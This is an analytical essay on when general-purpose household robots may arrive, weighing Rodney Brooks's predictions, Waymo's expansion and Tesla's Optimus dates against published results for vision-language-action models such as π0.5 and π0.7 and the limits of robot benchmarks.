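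The "by" dates are a better test because slow progress can prove them wrong. Several have turned out badly. Brooks expected two American companies to have launched people into orbit by 2022, but the second did so in 2024. He expected suborbital tourist flights more than once a week by 2026, but one of the two companies offering them has paused its flights and the other is still building new vehicles. He expected a conversational agent with long-term memory to be deployed by 2025, and now says that was too optimistic. He was clearly right that a "next big thing" in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027, although he admits he had no idea it would be large language models.

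When a well-known pessimist had to name a date by which something would happen, the date he chose was often too early. These misses are better evidence that hardware develops slowly than any number of correct predictions that something would not happen before a given date.

Brooks sometimes treats his no-earlier-than dates as rough arrival dates. In July he wrote that his 2030 and 2035 dates for home robots were "in real danger" because nobody had demonstrated one. A lack of progress makes a no-earlier-than date more likely to hold, so he seems to mean that he once expected such robots around those years and now expects them later.

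In July, Brooks also judged seven predictions ahead of their dates, including three dated 2028. On the one about elderly people, he pointed out that nobody had dependably demonstrated even one of the tasks, let alone several. For parcel delivery, the closest example he found was a 2019 film by a carmaker and a humanoid company, in which a robot got out of a van and took a package to a front step. Brooks calls this theatre, because the pavement was wide and the only obstacles were a scooter and three steps. His prediction also requires the robot to go inside. He is very probably right about both, since a robot would have to go from no convincing demonstration to deployment in about 17 months. His early verdict on the third 2028 prediction, about taxis, looks less certain.

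### How he marks Waymo

In 2018 Brooks predicted that it would be 2028 or later before driverless taxis operated in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, was in five cities at the start of 2026. Brooks expected it to reach ten by the end of the year and saw no way for it to then grow fivefold to 50 in 2027.

Waymo grew faster than that. It was in 14 cities on 2 September (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026) and 15 by 3 November (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County*, 2026). Some of these launches were partial at first. In San Diego and Tampa, Waymo began by inviting riders gradually, then announced on 14 October that anyone there could now use the app (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026). Even so, Waymo tripled its number of cities in ten months, and it would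 have to grow a little over threefold again to reach 50 by the end of 2027. Brooks's stated reason for closing the question held for less than four months, but he will probably still be right, because adding 35 cities in about a year is much harder than adding ten.

His definition of "driverless" matters even more. In 2018 he meant a car that needs no human help. Waymo's cars, he points out, rely on three groups of people:

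- customer agents, whom passengers can call from the car
- remote workers, who look at the camera images and give the car instructions, such as to ignore a traffic light that has lost power
- gig workers, who earn about $20 for jobs like closing a door that a passenger left open

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed how much the second group matters. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but at some, they sent requests for a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. The requests piled up, and stationary Waymos blocked junctions. The month before, Brooks had walked towards a Waymo three times to stop it squeezing past a lorry being unloaded outside his house. He suspects that a remote worker eventually told the car to turn around.

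Brooks relaxed his rule for the 50-city prediction and agreed to count taxis that get remote help. This was generous, since it makes the prediction easier to prove wrong. He did not relax the rule for another prediction, that a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points would come to a major city no earlier than 2032. In January 2025 he conceded that Waymo had something in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years early. He doesn't count it because people help the cars and because the cars choose where to stop, which is rarely at his own door. Read literally, the prediction might still hold because of the drop-off points. But if he had applied the relaxed rule to both predictions, he would have had to at least consider recording a miss of eight years.

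The strict rule is fair to the people who promised self-driving cars, because they promised cars that needed no help, but it is less suited to judging household robots. A Waymo worker gives high-level instructions and the car steers itself, so it isn't teleoperated in the way Tau Robotics' cleaning robots are. The important number is how many cars one worker can look after. The companies don't publish it, though Brooks says people believe a car gets help every few miles.

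### Self-driving cars from 1987 to 2026

In 1987 Brooks saw a talk about a car that drove itself on a motorway near Munich. Twenty years later the US defence research agency DARPA held its Urban Challenge, a race for driverless cars through the streets of a mock town. After that, people began to think such cars were practical. Most of the dates below up to 2012 come from Brooks's *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, and the 2009 date comes from Geo News' *Waymo robotaxi's availability, expansion to more states, and new features*.

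| Event | Year | Years since Munich | Years since the Urban Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway driving near Munich | 1987 | 0 | |
| DARPA Urban Challenge | 2007 | 20 | 0 |
| Google starts its self-driving project | 2009 | 22 | 2 |
| Brooks rides in a Google car on a public highway | 2012 | 25 | 5 |
| Waymo opens driverless rides to the public in the Phoenix suburbs | 2020 | 33 | 13 |
| Waymo offers driverless rides in San Francisco | 2022 | 35 | 15 |
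| Waymo operates in 15 US cities | 2026 | 39 | 19 |

Executives made many promises in the thirteen years between the Urban Challenge and the first public service. Brooks keeps a chart of 20 predictions by major executives, as they stood in 2017. Eighteen had fallen due by the end of 2025, some of them seven years earlier, and by his reckoning none had come true even late. A more lenient judge might give somebody credit for Waymo. Elon Musk's 2019 promise that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year failed by any standard. He expected many of them to be cars that customers already owned. *Musk schwärmt nach Tesla-Gewinneinbruch von Robotern*, an October 2026 report from the Swiss site cash.ch, gives the second quarter of 2027 as the new date for the first owners to send their cars out as taxis.

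The leaders also changed. Cruise, owned by General Motors, was the first to run a regular service in the centre of a major city. General Motors suspended the service in late 2023 after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just hit, and shut it down a year later.

Once Waymo's service worked, though, it grew quickly. UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* puts Waymo's paid rides at about 50,000 a week in May 2024 and more than 500,000 a week in early 2026. The fleet grew from 1,500 cars in May 2025 to more than 4,000 in September 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *Waymo Expands Robotaxi Service To Denver, San Diego And Tampa* (2026). But Brooks reports that Waymo pulled back from motorways in May 2026 after several safety incidents. Driverless taxis started later than the optimists of 2017 predicted, but then grew faster than the slow start suggested.

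### Whether cars are a good comparison

Figure's dishwasher film of January 2026 is a bit like the Urban Challenge. In both, machines did a long task by themselves in a place that people had prepared for it. If household robots took as long to progress from that stage as cars did, the first autonomous service open to the public would come in 2039. Figure's test in unfamiliar homes is perhaps closer to Brooks's ride on a public highway in 2012, and by that comparison the service would come in 2034. For a service to open by the end of 2029, today's robots would have to be about as advanced as Waymo's cars were in 2017.

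There are good reasons to expect general-purpose robots to take longer than self-driving cars did. Brooks points out that a driving program controls only the steering, engine and brakes, whereas a humanoid has around 80 joints and has to keep its balance. A robot that handles objects also has to touch them with the right amount of force, while a car has to avoid contact. Roads have lane markings and a legal code, and a company can map a city once and use the map for thousands of cars. No company can map every kitchen, and people move things around, so the maps would soon be out of date.

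Waymo can also pay someone $20 to shut a car door. A household robot that gets stuck behind a sofa has an owner nearby who can free it, but owners who have to do this often will stop using the robot.

Other differences favour robots. A car that makes a mistake at speed can kill someone, so Waymo needed extremely low failure rates before it could remove the driver. Most household mistakes only break a plate or ruin a shirt. A robot can also work slowly and stop whenever it is unsure, while a car that does this on a motorway is dangerous. Humanoids are a partial exception, because one that loses power may fall on somebody. Robot developers can start with neural networks and computer chips that didn't exist in 2007.

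Failures matter less for household robots than for cars, so companies can also sell the robots long before they work well. In a joke about Tesla's fans, a reader commenting on Electrek's *Elon Musk delays Tesla Optimus humanoid robot timeline* (2024) wrote that Musk could easily sell half a million humanoids that did nothing useful, while robotaxis "have to actually work". People will probably be able to buy a household robot sooner than the history of self-driving cars suggests. But that history may be a reasonable guide to when the robot will do the chores without help, since Waymo needed many years to gain the last few percentage points of reliability.

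### Tesla's dates for Optimus

Tesla has been developing a humanoid robot called Optimus since 2021, when it introduced the idea with a dancer in a robot costume. Elon Musk has since set several target dates for it.

| Date of statement | Musk's target | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Real tasks in Tesla's factories by the end of 2024, and sales to outside customers by the end of 2025 | Tesla claimed in June 2024 that two robots were working autonomously in its factories. It had sold none to outsiders by the end of 2025. |
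| July 2024 | Low production for Tesla's own use in 2025 and, "hopefully", high production for other companies in 2026 | Outside deliveries had not begun by November 2026. |
| January 2025 | 10,000 robots built in 2025 | A year later, Musk spoke of "several hundred units". |
| January 2026 | First shipments to commercial customers by 2027 | Open |
| October 2026 | Deliveries to outside companies from late 2027 | Open |

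The first two rows come from Electrek, and the next two from International Business Times' *Elon Musk Says Optimus Robots Will Ship to Customers in 2027*. The latest target comes from ABC Color's *Tesla prevé ampliar su flota de robotaxis a millones de vehículos* (2026), a Paraguayan report on Tesla's October earnings call. Musk told analysts that the first buyers would probably be industrial companies with dangerous or repetitive work, and that homes would come later. Tesla had started making the first units at its factory in Fremont, California, but still had to solve problems with design, reliability and AI.

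Members of the public may also have to wait until at least late 2027 to buy an Optimus. Motor1's *Tesla Could Soon Start Taking Orders For Its Humanoid Robot* reports that Musk has said public sales could start then if Tesla fixes the technical problems first. On 1 November 2026, he answered "No" when asked whether consumers could order one in December.

Over roughly two and a half years, Tesla's date for outside sales moved back by two years. If it kept slipping at that rate, each passing year would bring the first outside sales only about a fifth of a year closer, and they would come in the early 2030s. This extrapolation is crude and probably too pessimistic now that a production line exists, but it suggests that a date one year away should not be treated as almost certain.

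Musk has blamed part of the delay on China's export controls on the magnets in electric motors. "We had robots with no arms," he said at an event in October 2026, according to Teslarati's *Why Elon Musk's target date for buying an Optimus robot is harder*. But he estimates that the controls added two to three months, about a tenth of the total delay. He also described the hands as "shockingly difficult", which brings him closer to Brooks's view. Many of the parts have no existing suppliers, so he expects production to grow very slowly at first.

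Reports of Tesla's production targets vary. According to reports from its supply chain in early September, Tesla would be making about 1,000 robots a week by the end of that month and 2,500 a week by the end of the year. By October, the reported internal goal was more than 1,000 a week by the end of the year. These figures are second-hand, and Tesla has not published its own.

Forecasters already doubted Musk's dates. In November 2025, a related forecast listed on the page for Metaculus' *Will Tesla Bots be available to US consumers* (2024) had a median date of 23 May 2029 for sales to American consumers. It combined predictions from 161 people, and the middle half of the distribution ran from July 2027 to June 2033. If the probability is spread evenly within each quarter of the distribution, the chance of sales is about 31% by the end of 2027 and 54% before 2030. Forecasters also gave Tesla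 an 18% chance of being able to mass-produce humanoids by the end of 2027. These forecasts are a year old, but Musk's latest date for public sales is still well before their median.

Tesla's promises sometimes come true late. In 2025 Musk wanted robotaxis in Phoenix, San Francisco, Miami, Las Vegas, Dallas and Houston by the end of the year, and Brooks found none in any of them. By September 2026, dpa-AFX listed driverless Tesla rides in three of the six, as well as in Austin, Orlando and Tampa. A Chinese report on Tesla's results, 苏 (2026), *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*, gives a total of nearly 3.2 million driverless kilometres by the end of that month.

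If the September reports are right, Brooks dismissed Tesla too soon in one of his newer predictions. In March 2025, he wrote in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* that Waymo and Amazon's Zoox would decide the future of self-driving cars in the US, and added, "No one else matters." In July 2026, he still insisted that every Tesla taxi had a person in the front or in a car following behind.

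Another of the five predictions is that the dexterity of robots in real use will "remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". This is more pessimistic than his 2018 list, which allowed for dexterous hands from 2030. It is also hard to score, since he will presumably decide what counts as "pathetic".

### A robot in every home

Promises of household robots are much older than Optimus. In a January 2007 Scientific American article called "A Robot in Every Home", Bill Gates compared robotics to the personal-computer industry of the 1970s. He reported that South Korea's information ministry hoped to put a robot in every home there by 2013.

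Bill Gates's prediction of a robot in every home has not come true. He was right that millions of people would buy robots, but they bought ones built for narrow tasks, such as vacuuming. Personal computers spread partly because the same machine could run any program, and nobody has yet built a household robot that versatile.

Brooks's January review includes a slide from a talk he gave in 1998, six years after his group started on its first humanoid. He admits that the slide is "pretty much the sales pitch" that humanoid companies use today. His later company, Rethink Robotics, delivered thousands of robots with humanoid upper bodies between 2012 and 2018, but they went to factories and laboratories.

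Some current promises are bigger than Gates's. Brooks cites the head of one humanoid company who expects to have robots in 10% of American households by 2030. That would be about 13 million homes, nearly four times the number of domestic humanoids that Metaculus forecasters expected to be sold worldwide before 2031. Brooks argues that no technology has spread nearly this fast, not even mobile phones or the internet, which already worked when people bought them.

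### Predictions that were too pessimistic

Broken promises are easier to find than developments that came early, partly because companies make promises in public and sceptics often don't give dates. But Waymo is in 15 cities, more than the ten Brooks expected, and its San Francisco service also came early if remote help is allowed. Banks have also had to raise some of their forecasts of humanoid shipments.

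Robot grippers are a smaller example. In 2018 Brooks wrote that the hands of widely used robots had not improved in 40 years. Since then, suction grippers have become much better at picking objects out of jumbled piles, in laboratories and in warehouses. Their cups bend to fit whatever they touch, so the robot needs far less control over its grip. Packaging makers have helped by choosing plastics that don't tear under suction. This progress came from a simple device in a setting that people had adapted to it. Jointed hands, which a general-purpose robot would be more likely to need, hardly improved.

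Brooks was most surprised by the growth in launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket. Total launches rose from 46 by the start of 2018 to 582 by the start of 2026, which he calculates as growth of 38% a year for eight years. He had made no prediction about this, but he says he did not foresee anything like that number. Falcon 9 was already a working product in 2018, as Waymo's taxi service was in 2024, and in both cases sceptics underestimated how fast a company could expand something that worked. Household robots don't yet work well enough for the same kind of growth to begin.

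### Brooks's four time scales

In August 2026 Brooks argued that so many predictions fail because technology moves at four different speeds and people keep confusing them.

| Process | Typical time | One of his examples |
|---|---|---|
| A research idea becomes a solid laboratory demonstration | 10 to 20 years, sometimes far longer | Neural networks, from a first model in 1943 to a breakthrough in image recognition in 2012 |
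| Hype spreads | Months | "AI agents", absent from San Francisco's bus adverts in mid-2025 and on nearly all the AI ones a year later |
| A well-engineered product reaches mass use | 20 years or more for software, longer for hardware | Linux, begun in 1991 and adopted by Microsoft in 2012 |
| A technology reshapes the economy | More than 50 years of wide use | Electricity in homes, shipping containers |

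Deployment depends on supply chains, customer support and people's willingness to change their habits, and none of those speeds up because of a new paper. This is easiest to forget just after a laboratory success, when researchers publish a major improvement every six months or so and onlookers assume that products will improve and spread at the same pace. That pattern fits self-driving cars quite well. It also fits Optimus, whose target dates slipped while videos of humanoids kept getting better.

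In 1985 Brooks published a method for a robot to correct its map when it recognises a place it has already visited. He says in *Deployment at scale takes decades* that the method took about 30 years to start becoming practical, even with hundreds of people working on it. He advises people to "just laugh" when they hear that a barely working demonstration will change the world in two years.

One reader objected that the cycles are getting shorter, and suggested that a change that once took 20 to 50 years might now take ten. Brooks replied that this was the "this time is different" mistake, which everyone had made in all of his examples, and compared the reader to people who expect to be alive for the Second Coming. That is a fair description of how people fool themselves, but it doesn't show whether cycles have shortened. One could measure that by comparing adoption times across a large sample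 of technologies. Brooks gives a handful of examples, all chosen after he knew how they had turned out, and they don't include Waymo's tenfold growth in rides in under two years.

It is also unclear when to start counting. Self-driving cars took 33 years to reach the public if one starts in Munich, but 13 if one starts at the Urban Challenge. Language models took about 80 years to get from the first model of a neuron to ChatGPT, but only five from the 2017 paper that introduced their basic design. For humanoids, the research stage ought to be over if one counts from 1992, when Brooks began building them, but it has barely begun if one counts from the first vision-language-action models a few years ago. The four time scales are compatible with both conclusions, so we can't use them to predict whether a convincing demonstration will come before 2030.

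They are more useful against predictions of mass adoption. A claim that a tenth of American homes will have a humanoid by 2030 requires the third process to finish in about three years, starting from robots that still fail at nearly half their chores. Manifold's question requires only that somebody develop one good robot and put it in some real homes, so Brooks's argument about deployment barely applies to it.

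## Experiments on robots trained to do many tasks

In April 2025, Physical Intelligence reported that its robots could tidy unfamiliar homes, which it believed was a first for a system that learns the whole job from data. A year later, it reported that a newer model succeeded 60% to 80% of the time on tasks that were missing from its training or that it had never done with that type of robot. Experiments like these are the best evidence that a general-purpose robot is possible before 2030, though in nearly all of them developers tested their own models.

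### Training a model to move a robot

A vision-language-action model begins as a vision-language model, a neural network trained on text and images from the web. It can already recognize objects such as saucepans and colanders, but it hasn't learned to move them. Developers then train it on recordings of robots at work, usually with a person operating the robot remotely. Each recording contains the camera images, the positions of the robot's joints, the instruction and the movements that followed.

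This second stage is called imitation learning. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, describe it as choosing the model's settings, θ, to maximise

E[ log π_θ(a | o, ℓ) ].

Here *o* is what the robot senses at a given moment, ℓ is the instruction, and *a* is the short sequence of movements the operator made next. π_θ(a | o, ℓ) is the probability the model assigns to that sequence, and E is the average over all recordings. Training therefore makes the model more likely to do what the operator did. The formula contains no term for whether the dishes ended up clean, so developers have to get good results by choosing good recordings.

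The developers of π0.5 wanted it to control wheeled, two-armed robots doing chores in homes, but only about 400 hours of its training recordings came from such robots doing that work. Those recordings supplied 2.4% of the examples in the first phase of robot training. The rest came from arms fixed in place in other homes, laboratory robots, captioned web images and labels that divide a chore into steps.

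The developers next fine-tuned the model for household work. They kept only successful recordings below a certain length and added people's spoken-style instructions for each step of a chore. They also attached an "action expert", a smaller network that produces the movements. Developers can then fine-tune the model again for a single task.

### From camera images to movement

When π0.5 is running, it repeats a short cycle:

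1. The cameras and joint sensors record the robot's surroundings and position.
2. The model reads the request, such as "clean the bedroom", and writes down a smaller step, such as "pick up the pillow".
3. The action expert uses the images and the smaller step to produce 50 sets of target positions for the joints, which cover one second of movement.
4. Simple controllers drive the motors towards those targets.

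In symbols, if ℓ̂ is the smaller step, the model splits its decision into two parts:

π_θ(a, ℓ̂ | o, ℓ) = π_θ(a | o, ℓ̂) × π_θ(ℓ̂ | o, ℓ).

Once the model has chosen a step such as "pick up the pillow", its movements depend on that step and the images, and no longer on the instruction "clean the bedroom". The model can therefore learn housekeeping from text and images while learning to grip from other robots. But if it chooses a bad step, it makes a useless movement competently. Black and colleagues saw their robot open and close the same drawer several times while putting things away.

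A robot that carried out the full second of movement before looking again would be slow to notice a slipping shirt. In *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), the paper on Physical Intelligence's April 2026 model, the robots carried out only 15 or 25 of the 50 steps before switching to a new plan, which for most of them meant a new plan every 0.3 or 0.5 seconds. The model takes 38 to 127 milliseconds to produce each plan on an Nvidia H100, a chip built for data centres. A household robot would therefore need a smaller model, an expensive computer or a fast connection to a remote computer.

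### How flow matching chooses a path

A robot often has more than one good way to move. Suppose a mug stands between the robot's hand and a spoon, and half the operators reached 10 cm to the left of the mug while the other half reached 10 cm to the right. A model trained to predict a single path with the smallest squared error would average the two and knock over the mug.

Flow matching avoids this by training the network to turn random noise into a movement. During training, the computer blends a recorded movement *a* with noise ω:

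a^τ = τa + (1 − τ)ω.

At τ = 0 the blend is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the recorded movement. The network *f* receives the blend along with the images and instruction, and it learns to predict ω − a, the direction from the movement back to the noise. The penalty for a wrong prediction is

‖ω − a − f(a^τ, o, ℓ)‖².

When the robot is working, the model has no recorded movement to copy, so it starts with pure noise and repeatedly steps in the opposite direction to the vector it predicts. π0.5 takes ten steps, so if they are equal, each subtracts a tenth of that vector. Some random starting points lead to the left of the mug and others to the right, and few end in the middle. The model produces continuous joint positions, which suit smooth movement.

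Developers can also represent movements as tokens, the discrete units from which language models build text. This makes training much faster, but a robot has to wait while the model produces the tokens one after another. Black and colleagues used tokens in the first phase of training and added flow matching in the second.

### What reinforcement learning adds

A model that only imitates people picks up their hesitations. It also gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes, because the operators made different ones. In reinforcement learning, the robot attempts the task itself and receives a reward, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure. Training then makes the choices that led to high rewards more likely. The quantity to maximise becomes the expected total reward over the robot's own attempts:

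E[ r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T ].

This objective does depend on whether the job gets done. But somebody has to provide a real robot, reset the scene after each attempt and judge the result. In November 2025, Physical Intelligence applied reinforcement learning to its π0.6 model to raise its success rate and speed, and called the result π*0.6. In March 2026, the company announced a method for precise tasks that needs only a few hours of data.

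The improved versions of π0.6 were specialists, each trained for a task such as making espresso, folding laundry or assembling boxes. Ai and colleagues wanted one model that could do all of these equally well. They trained π0.7 on the specialists' attempts, along with clumsy human demonstrations and failures, but labelled each recording with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When the robot is working, they ask the model for quality 5, no mistakes and a speed faster than about 85% of the recordings.

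According to the paper, π0.7 matched the specialists on all of their tasks and completed more boxes and difficult laundry items per hour than they did. It did worse on every task when the researchers removed either the labels or the recordings of robots' own attempts.

They also tested the labels separately by training eight models to fold T-shirts and shorts. The models learned from the best 30%, 50%, 80% or 100% of human recordings, with and without labels. With labels, the models kept improving as the training data grew to include worse recordings. Without labels, more data could make the model worse. If this holds for other tasks, developers can use much of the data they previously threw away, and a company with many robots in service can learn from its robots' failures.

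### π0.5 in unfamiliar homes

Black and colleagues tested π0.5 in three real homes that were not in its training data. The robots had to put dishes in a sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket, with ten trials for each. The tasks typically took two to five minutes. The homes and objects were new to the robots, but the tasks and the kinds of object were familiar.

The researchers report that π0.5 succeeded consistently, but they gave credit for partial progress, so a robot that put half the dishes in the sink scored roughly 50%. It had persistent trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles and with cabinets that were hard to open. It also had difficulty wiping up a spill when its arm blocked the camera's view.

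Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π0.5* (2025), reports that the model completed 83% of the individual steps in cleaning tasks. In another test, it moved 94% of the named objects into a drawer, even though they belonged to categories missing from its robot training. The second test was a simpler job, so the higher figure doesn't mean that unfamiliar objects are easier. At 83% per step, if the steps are independent, a robot would put away all of six items only about a third of the time (0.83^6 ≈ 33%).

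The same tests show which training data helped the robot handle new objects. Without web data, success with unfamiliar categories of objects fell from 94% to 74%. Without the recordings from fixed arms in other homes, it fell to 31%. Although fixed arms can't drive around a kitchen, their recordings mattered more than any other data source the company removed individually. This is encouraging for developers because fixed arms are lighter than mobile robots and easier to carry from house to house.

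π0.5 was also fairly good at deciding what to do next. When Black and colleagues had an expert choose the steps in its place, the robot did slightly worse than when the model chose for itself. It did worst when GPT-4, a general language model, chose them. The expert was presumably better at tidying up, but π0.5 may have been better at picking steps that it could carry out.

### How performance grows with data

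To find out how many homes a model needs to learn from, Black and colleagues trained versions of π0.5 on household recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. Each version was trained on the same number of unique examples in this stage, so adding locations increased the variety of the data but not the amount. They then tested the models in mock kitchens and bedrooms.

Performance generally rose with the number of training locations. With 104, the model did about as well as a comparison model that had trained in the test rooms. This suggests that training in roughly a hundred homes can be enough for a robot to do as well in unfamiliar rooms as in familiar ones, at least for four tidying tasks in rooms that the company built. But the comparison model made mistakes even in rooms it had trained in, so matching it doesn't make the robot reliable.

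The model also needed data from outside the hundred homes. A version trained on all 104 locations, but without the data from other robots and the web, did significantly worse.

Ai and colleagues tested the value of varied *tasks* in a similar way. They trained one model without the fifth of their robot data that covered the widest range of tasks, and another without a random fifth. Both models had the same amount of data, but the first was much worse at short tasks it had never seen. Variety therefore helps in both cases, and recording more hours of the same chores will probably help less than recording new ones.

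Other companies are now collecting far more data. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, a paper from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, describes a model that learned from more than 100,000 hours of recordings of people handling objects with hand-held grippers, which can be made without a robot. That is more than 250 times the 400 hours of household recordings used to train π0.5. Xiaomi says the model can follow instructions for many tasks in unfamiliar places without further training, and can learn new tasks from few examples. The comparison of hours somewhat overstates Xiaomi's advantage, because π0.5 also learned from several other kinds of data, and an hour with a hand-held gripper may teach a robot less than an hour of operating the robot itself. Even so, a dataset this large weakens the argument that robot data will remain too scarce.

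There is less evidence from actual use. Weave uses Physical Intelligence's models in its laundry robots. Physical Intelligence reports that using Weave's data in the early training of π0.6, as well as in fine-tuning, halved the number of times a person had to step in per load and cut repeated missed grasps by 42%. Both companies have an interest in this result, and the robot was doing one job that it had trained for. Still, halving the interventions is a large gain from also using the same recordings earlier in training.

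### Pretrained models against specialists

General training is only worthwhile if it beats training a separate model for each job. The most careful comparison is the Toyota Research Institute's *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025). The researchers trained one model on many tasks, fine-tuned it for individual tasks, and compared it with models trained on only one task each. They ran about 1,800 trials on real robots and 47,000 in simulation. The real-robot trials were blind and randomised, so the people running them didn't know which model was in control and couldn't favour one.

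The pretrained model was more successful, coped better with changed conditions and needed only a fraction of the data to learn a complex new task. Toyota tested its own models, but the tests were blind and included many trials, so they are stronger evidence than most company results. They support the modest claim that training on many tasks reduces the data needed to teach a robot the next one. The robot still has to be taught each new task, so this isn't transfer in the strict sense.

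Physical Intelligence's "Robot Olympics" in December 2025 showed how much robots could learn from such teaching. The company fine-tuned its latest model separately on household challenges that included spreading peanut butter, inserting a key and turning a shirt the right way out. The man who devised the challenges told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. He had expected the key and the peanut butter to require a sense of force, which the company's robots lack.

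Rivière and Denain put the average success rate at about 52%, although the magazine's headline was that robots had beaten the test. The robots failed nearly half their attempts at tasks they had specially trained for. We can learn a lot from this result about what the hardware can do, but very little about whether robots can apply their training to new tasks.

By April 2026, Physical Intelligence no longer needed separate models for at least some of these tasks. Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 came close to the fine-tuned versions at making the sandwich, turning the shirt and driving through a self-closing door, as well as at peeling vegetables and changing a bin bag. These tasks were in its training data, so the advance was fitting many skills into one model.

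### New tasks and unfamiliar robots

The tests of π0.7 most relevant to general-purpose robots used tasks for which the company had deliberately collected no robot data. The model could press the plunger of a French press, scoop rice into a cooker, wipe headphones and spin a desk fan. These tasks are all short, and each resembles something a robot might have learned elsewhere.

Longer tasks were harder. Ai and colleagues found that the robot couldn't cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when simply asked to. A person had to talk it through the job with instructions such as "open the air fryer", which the researchers call coaching. The earlier models mostly couldn't follow the coach, but π0.7 could. The team then used the coach's instructions to train the part of the system that chooses the steps, without recording any new arm movements. After that, the robot did about as well without the coach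 as with one.

An owner might be happy to teach a robot this way, since it is much more like showing a new cleaner round the house than operating the robot remotely for nine hours. But someone still has to collect the instructions and train the robot again, and the published tests cover only a handful of tasks. The air fryer task consisted of opening the machine, putting in a potato and closing it.

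π0.7 gets help with unfamiliar instructions from a second model, which generates pictures of what the scene should look like a few seconds later. The robot then moves so as to make the picture come true. Ai and colleagues tested this on a robot that had learned to move food from a fridge to a microwave but had never practised the reverse. The pictures were critical to its success. They also require a lot of computing, since generating one takes 1.25 seconds on four H100 chips.

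In the most striking experiment, Physical Intelligence used its model π0.7 to fold a shirt with a pair of industrial arms for which it had no laundry data. The company had collected its folding data on smaller, lighter arms, whose operators often tilted the gripper. The model instead gripped the cloth from directly above, which suited the longer, heavier industrial arms better.

Ten of the company's most experienced operators tried the same job by remote control, also for the first time on those arms. They succeeded 80.6% of the time, and π0.7 succeeded 80% of the time. The shirt started flat on the table, and only a full score for the fold counted as a success.

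The match is less exact than it looks. The operators made only 30 attempts, so their true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 90%. The reported 80.6% is also slightly odd, because no whole number of successes out of 30 gives that figure, although 25 out of 31 would. The paper doesn't state how many attempts the model made. The operators were also using arms that are awkward to control remotely, and a person folding the shirt by hand would hardly ever fail. Even so, the model transferred a delicate skill to a very different machine without any practice. If this works widely, companies won't have to collect data from scratch each time they change robots.

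Overall, Ai and colleagues report that success rates are often above 90% for tasks in the training data, and between 60% and 80% for new tasks or new pairings of task and robot. They acknowledge that it is hard to know what is new, because their data set is so large that it may contain a similar action under another name, and because robots or people in outside data had used similar kitchen appliances. They argue that this makes little practical difference, since an owner cares only whether the robot does what it is told. That is true for requests similar to something in the data, but the uncertainty matters more for forecasts, because nobody knows how quickly success falls as requests become more unusual.

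### Why the percentages can't be compared

Each company chooses its own tasks, objects, robots and scoring rules. The table shows how much these differ, even among results that people might quote as a robot's "success rate". The developer ran the test in every case.

| Test | What was new to the robot | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, cleaning tasks | Place and individual objects | Share of steps completed | 83% |
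| π0.5, moving named objects | Place and category of object | Share of objects moved | 94% |
| Robot Olympics | Separate training for each task | Successful attempts | About 52% |
| π0.7, folding a shirt | The robot's arms | Full score for the fold | 80% |
| π0.7, range for unseen work | Task, or pairing of task and robot | Successful attempts | 60–80% |
| Figure's humanoids in 30 homes | Place | Whole chore finished | 56% |

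The last two rows aren't enough to conclude that Physical Intelligence is ahead of Figure, because the tests differed. Figure's robots had to complete entire chores, while several of π0.7's unseen tasks involve one or two actions with a single object.

Physical Intelligence also gives partial credit, with up to 12 points for changing a bin bag. A robot that took out the old bag and put the bin back under the sink without a new bag would get nine points, or 75%, even though the bin wouldn't be ready to use.

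Success rates measured over a small number of trials are noisy. If a robot succeeds eight times out of ten, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere between 44% and 97%. Two laboratories could test identical robots ten times each and report 60% and 90%. The score also depends on the time limit, where each object starts, and whether the tester rescues a stuck robot.

### Tests run by outsiders

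One solution is to have other people run the models and compare them directly. RoboArena, a community project, does this with volunteers who test pairs of models. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?*, a blog post, argues for such tournaments because robot tests are expensive and direct comparisons require fewer of them. Using tasks from many people also makes it harder for developers to train for the test.

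The results of many contests can be combined into a rating like a chess player's. Under the standard Elo formula, the chance that model A beats model B is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. A lead of 200 points implies a win about 76% of the time. But a rating shows only which model is better. If one model usually drops the cup and another always does, the first gets a high rating and still can't be trusted with a cup. A forecaster who wants to know when robots will reach 95% reliability can't get the answer from a ranking.

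Volunteers can also distort the results. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, another post on the same blog, discusses attempts to game RoboArena. Some teams volunteered to test models but often left their assigned evaluations unfinished. This could inflate their own model's results if they dropped the contests it was losing. A model that wins half its contests would appear to win 60% if a third of its losses went unrecorded. The post treats the problem as a sign that teams have begun to care about their ranking.

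Outside tests are useful for checking whether one model is better than another, but they have not yet confirmed the main claims about π0.5 or π0.7 in unfamiliar homes. Companies could make their own results more convincing by running blind trials, as Toyota did.

### The pace from 2025 to late 2026

Progress is easiest to measure when one laboratory runs old and new models on the same test. Ai and colleagues compared π0.5, π0.6 and π0.7, which the company released over about a year, in 14 scenarios across four unfamiliar kitchens and two unfamiliar bedrooms. Each model had to follow a series of three to six instructions. π0.7 did significantly better than both older models.

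The gap was wider when a robot had to use skills learned on a different machine. π0.5 did very poorly at putting a pouch in a backpack with small arms after learning the task on large ones, while π0.6 did quite well. The older models failed more often at putting shirts in a bag with one large arm after learning from a robot with two small ones, and π0.7 was clearly better. These comparisons probably favour the newest model somewhat, since its developers chose the tests. But an improvement from very poor to good in a year is hard to explain by the choice of tests alone.

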